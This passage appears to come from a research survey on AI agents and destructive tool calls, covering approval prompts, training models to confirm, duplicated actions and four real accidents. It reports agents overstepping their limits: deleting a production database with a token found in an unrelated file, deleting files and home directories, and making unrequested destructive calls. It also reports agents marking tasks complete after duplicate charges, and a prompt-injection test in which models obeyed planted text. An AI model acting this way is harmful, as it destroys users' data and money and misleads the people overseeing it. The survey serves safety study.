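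The lack of an approval step also helps attackers who plant instructions in text that an agent reads. Yao and colleagues tested this attack with a harmless notes server. Several inexpensive models often obeyed the planted text and deleted a note that the user hadn't asked them to delete. Nothing prevented the deletion when the server only labeled its tool as destructive.

### Asking about every tool not marked safe

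To find out which change would help most, Yao and colleagues worked out, for each of the 269 destructive tools, which of the 25 applications would require a person to approve the call under default settings. The last column below covers harmless tools that their search rules had flagged as possibly destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User has to approve a harmless tool |
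|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses until a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Showing users the servers' approval requests does little to prevent harm, because most destructive tools never send one. If every server required a response, no call would run without approval, but most calls would fail because the host application can't display the request. Some of these would be calls the user had already approved in the host's own prompt. Yao and colleagues suggest letting the host tell the server that it obtains approval, so that the server would need to refuse a call only when the user hadn't been asked.

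Having every host prompt the user before running any tool not marked safe is by far the most effective change that still lets tools work. It also follows MCP's cautious defaults. The remaining 5.4% are tools with false safety labels. A host could catch some of these by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but it would then prompt more often.

The drawback is many more prompts for harmless tools. The 82.6% covers only tools that look dangerous. For all tools, the earlier rough estimates of how many are destructive or marked safe imply that the host would prompt for 38 to 66 of every 100. About 18 of these prompts would be justified, and the other 20 to 48 would be for harmless tools. The share of unjustified prompts is probably higher for actual calls, since agents read far more often than they delete.

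People who see many needless prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as prompt fatigue. Yao and colleagues counted whether an approval step exists, not whether anyone reads it. Suppose users approve a share c of prompts without reading them. With the stricter default, the share of pairs that run without a real decision would be about

5.4% + 94% × c

This reaches the current 60.7% only when c is about 59%. By this measure, the stricter default would still be an improvement if users ignored half of their prompts, even assuming they read every prompt they get today. But the calculation leaves out the time users lose and the risk that they get annoyed and turn prompts off.

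### Do models act on effect information?

Hosts would need fewer prompts if models asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach this to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in EffectWorld's simulated office. Its instructions were to confirm before any irreversible action, but by default it couldn't see which tools EffectWorld declares destructive.

In the office, training raised the model's completion rate on 498 test tasks from 53% to 99% and reduced the number of destructive calls it made without asking from 94 to zero.

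Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the model in an online shop with 17 tools that it had never seen. The table shows how often different versions paid, cancelled an order or requested a refund without asking, over 547 tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks and public examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| The same, with effects shown in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
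| The same as the second row, plus examples of declining when no offered tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |

The trained versions of the model were better at shopping but less careful with the user's money. They often paid for an item without asking, and if the user then objected to the wording of the answer, they paid again. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to ask for confirmation when it saw the names of particular office tools, rather than when a tool was destructive.

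Showing the effects helped a little. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the drop from 24 unconfirmed calls to 19 could be chance. The researchers also renamed many of the office tools in this version's training data, so the improvement may not come from the labels alone. Examples of declining taught the model to recognise when a tool didn't fit the request, but when a tool did fit, the model became more likely to use it without asking.

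The same thing happened with three other small models, which made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Unconfirmed calls rose partly because some of these models hardly used tools before training. All four models have at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in commercial agents.

*CAREFUL-Bench* tested somewhat larger models without training them. Kovalenko and Redchych added MCP-style hints to the function descriptions in the Berkeley benchmark and ran it on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The hints made no measurable difference. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points, and unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The researchers didn't tell the models to use the hints and haven't yet tested whether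 doing so would help.

They also tested whether models ask for permission when a simulated user is there to answer. In 712 conversations, the task required at least one destructive call. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best, but it completed only six of these with every destructive call confirmed. The user had said yes before 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls. Asking questions made Haiku more successful, but mostly because it asked what the user meant.

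This is less serious than it sounds, because users in the benchmark ask for these actions and supply all the details. A sensible human assistant might not check again before sending a message the user had just dictated.

The destructive calls that nobody requested are more worrying. Haiku made 201 of them in 800 conversations under the standard test, and the open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 293. These counts depend on how "destructive" is defined, and Haiku's falls to 70 under one researcher's narrower definition. Several open models made many of these calls by using a destructive function when the one they needed was missing.

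### When a known effect happens twice

An agent can also do harm with an action that the user requested, if the action happens twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The simulator introduces faults and keeps a hidden record of every change. Each task told the agent to perform every action exactly once. For the six strongest models, the results depended heavily on the fault:

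| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicated action |
|---|---|---|
| The service made the change, but its reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | An ordinary success message | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually checked whether the change had happened before trying again. This works when only the reply got lost. If the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the agent sends another request, and both take effect.

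Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. If an agent always completes the task within time T when its first request is lost, it must do so by sending a second request. Let λ be the delay before a change becomes visible to the agent. If the first request isn't lost but takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent sees nothing before its second request that would tell the two cases apart. It therefore sends the second request, and the action happens twice.

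Being able to check past actions can even make things worse. When a service offered no way to look them up, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13% of actions across the faults that Li compared. When the service did offer a lookup, they relied on the results and duplicated about 30%.

The most effective remedy was a retry key, also called an idempotency key. When Li changed the services to accept a key for every action that isn't safe to repeat, the agents supplied one in 98% of runs without further prompting. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the four models in this test. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key when retrying.

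Waiting before checking also works if the agent knows the longest possible delay, but services rarely publish that figure. When delays ran up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking got 84% of tasks right and took about 50 minutes per task. Agents whose software attached keys automatically got 94% right and took a minute and a half per task.

The agents knew that charging a customer twice would be wrong, but they often had no safe way to check whether they were about to do it. They also couldn't warn the user afterwards. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

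### Four accidents

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway, which hosted the database. Crane had created the token for managing internet domains and didn't know it could delete anything.

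The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits what happened.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes one of Crane's claims, that nobody could limit what a Railway token does. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both agree that this token allowed far more than its purpose required. A customer who made such a deletion on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data, as both sides confirm in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

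In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. The original Reddit post is gone, so only news reports remain. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy some files and repair the copies without touching the originals. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the originals. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself.

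OpenAI's Codex deleted some users' home directories through a simpler mistake. Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated a handful of reports for OpenAI, found that the model had most often tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then deleted the real home directory instead. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox.

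The fourth accident is the one from February in which an agent ran `terraform destroy` after loading an old state file, and deleted an online course platform's database. The four compare as follows:

| Accident | Did the agent know the effect? | What it got wrong | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, it sent a request to delete a volume | It took the production volume for a test one | A token that could only manage domains, or a prompt that named the production database |
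| 48,000 files | Only in part, since it meant to delete files but not these | It didn't recognise the links | A dry run that showed each file's real location, or a sandbox that allowed changes only in the test copy |
| Home directories | Yes | It deleted the wrong directory | The sandbox that these users had turned off |
| Terraform | Yes, the command destroys everything in the state file | The state file listed the production systems | A person reading the plan, or credentials that couldn't delete those systems |

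In three of the four cases, the agent knew what kind of change it was making but made it to the wrong thing. A destructive hint would have added nothing, because it is already clear from the name `volumeDelete` that the call deletes a volume. The PocketOS agent also couldn't have received a hint, because it sent its request directly from the command line instead of calling an annotated tool.

A precise effect bound might not have helped either, unless it used terms the user would recognise. Railway identifies the volume by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`. A prompt asking whether to delete `3d2c42fb` would have been accurate, but a busy person might well have approved it. "Delete the production database your customers are using?" describes the same effect and would probably have stopped the deletion. A label on the tool would not be enough to produce that question, because the host would also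 have to look up what the volume is for.

Unknown effects still made two of these accidents worse. In the Terraform case, the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. At PocketOS, Crane believed the same had happened, but according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. In both cases, the owners learned what had happened to their backups only after they needed them.

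Reported accidents aren't a random sample, so we can't conclude from these four that wrong targets cause most of the harm. People notice a missing database within minutes, and it makes a good story. If a tool uploads a private document to another company, the user may never notice. Few people write a post about a prompt that stopped a deletion. All four accidents also involved agents with broad access to a computer or a cloud account, so we can learn little from them about assistants that can only manage a calendar.

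After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour period for undoing a deletion to requests from programs. This protects customers even if the agent picks the wrong volume, the token is too powerful and nobody reads the prompt. But an undo period for deleted volumes doesn't restore overwritten credentials. The user murphycrews reported in *Incident Report* that Railway's own agent had overwritten working credentials and deployed the result without asking.
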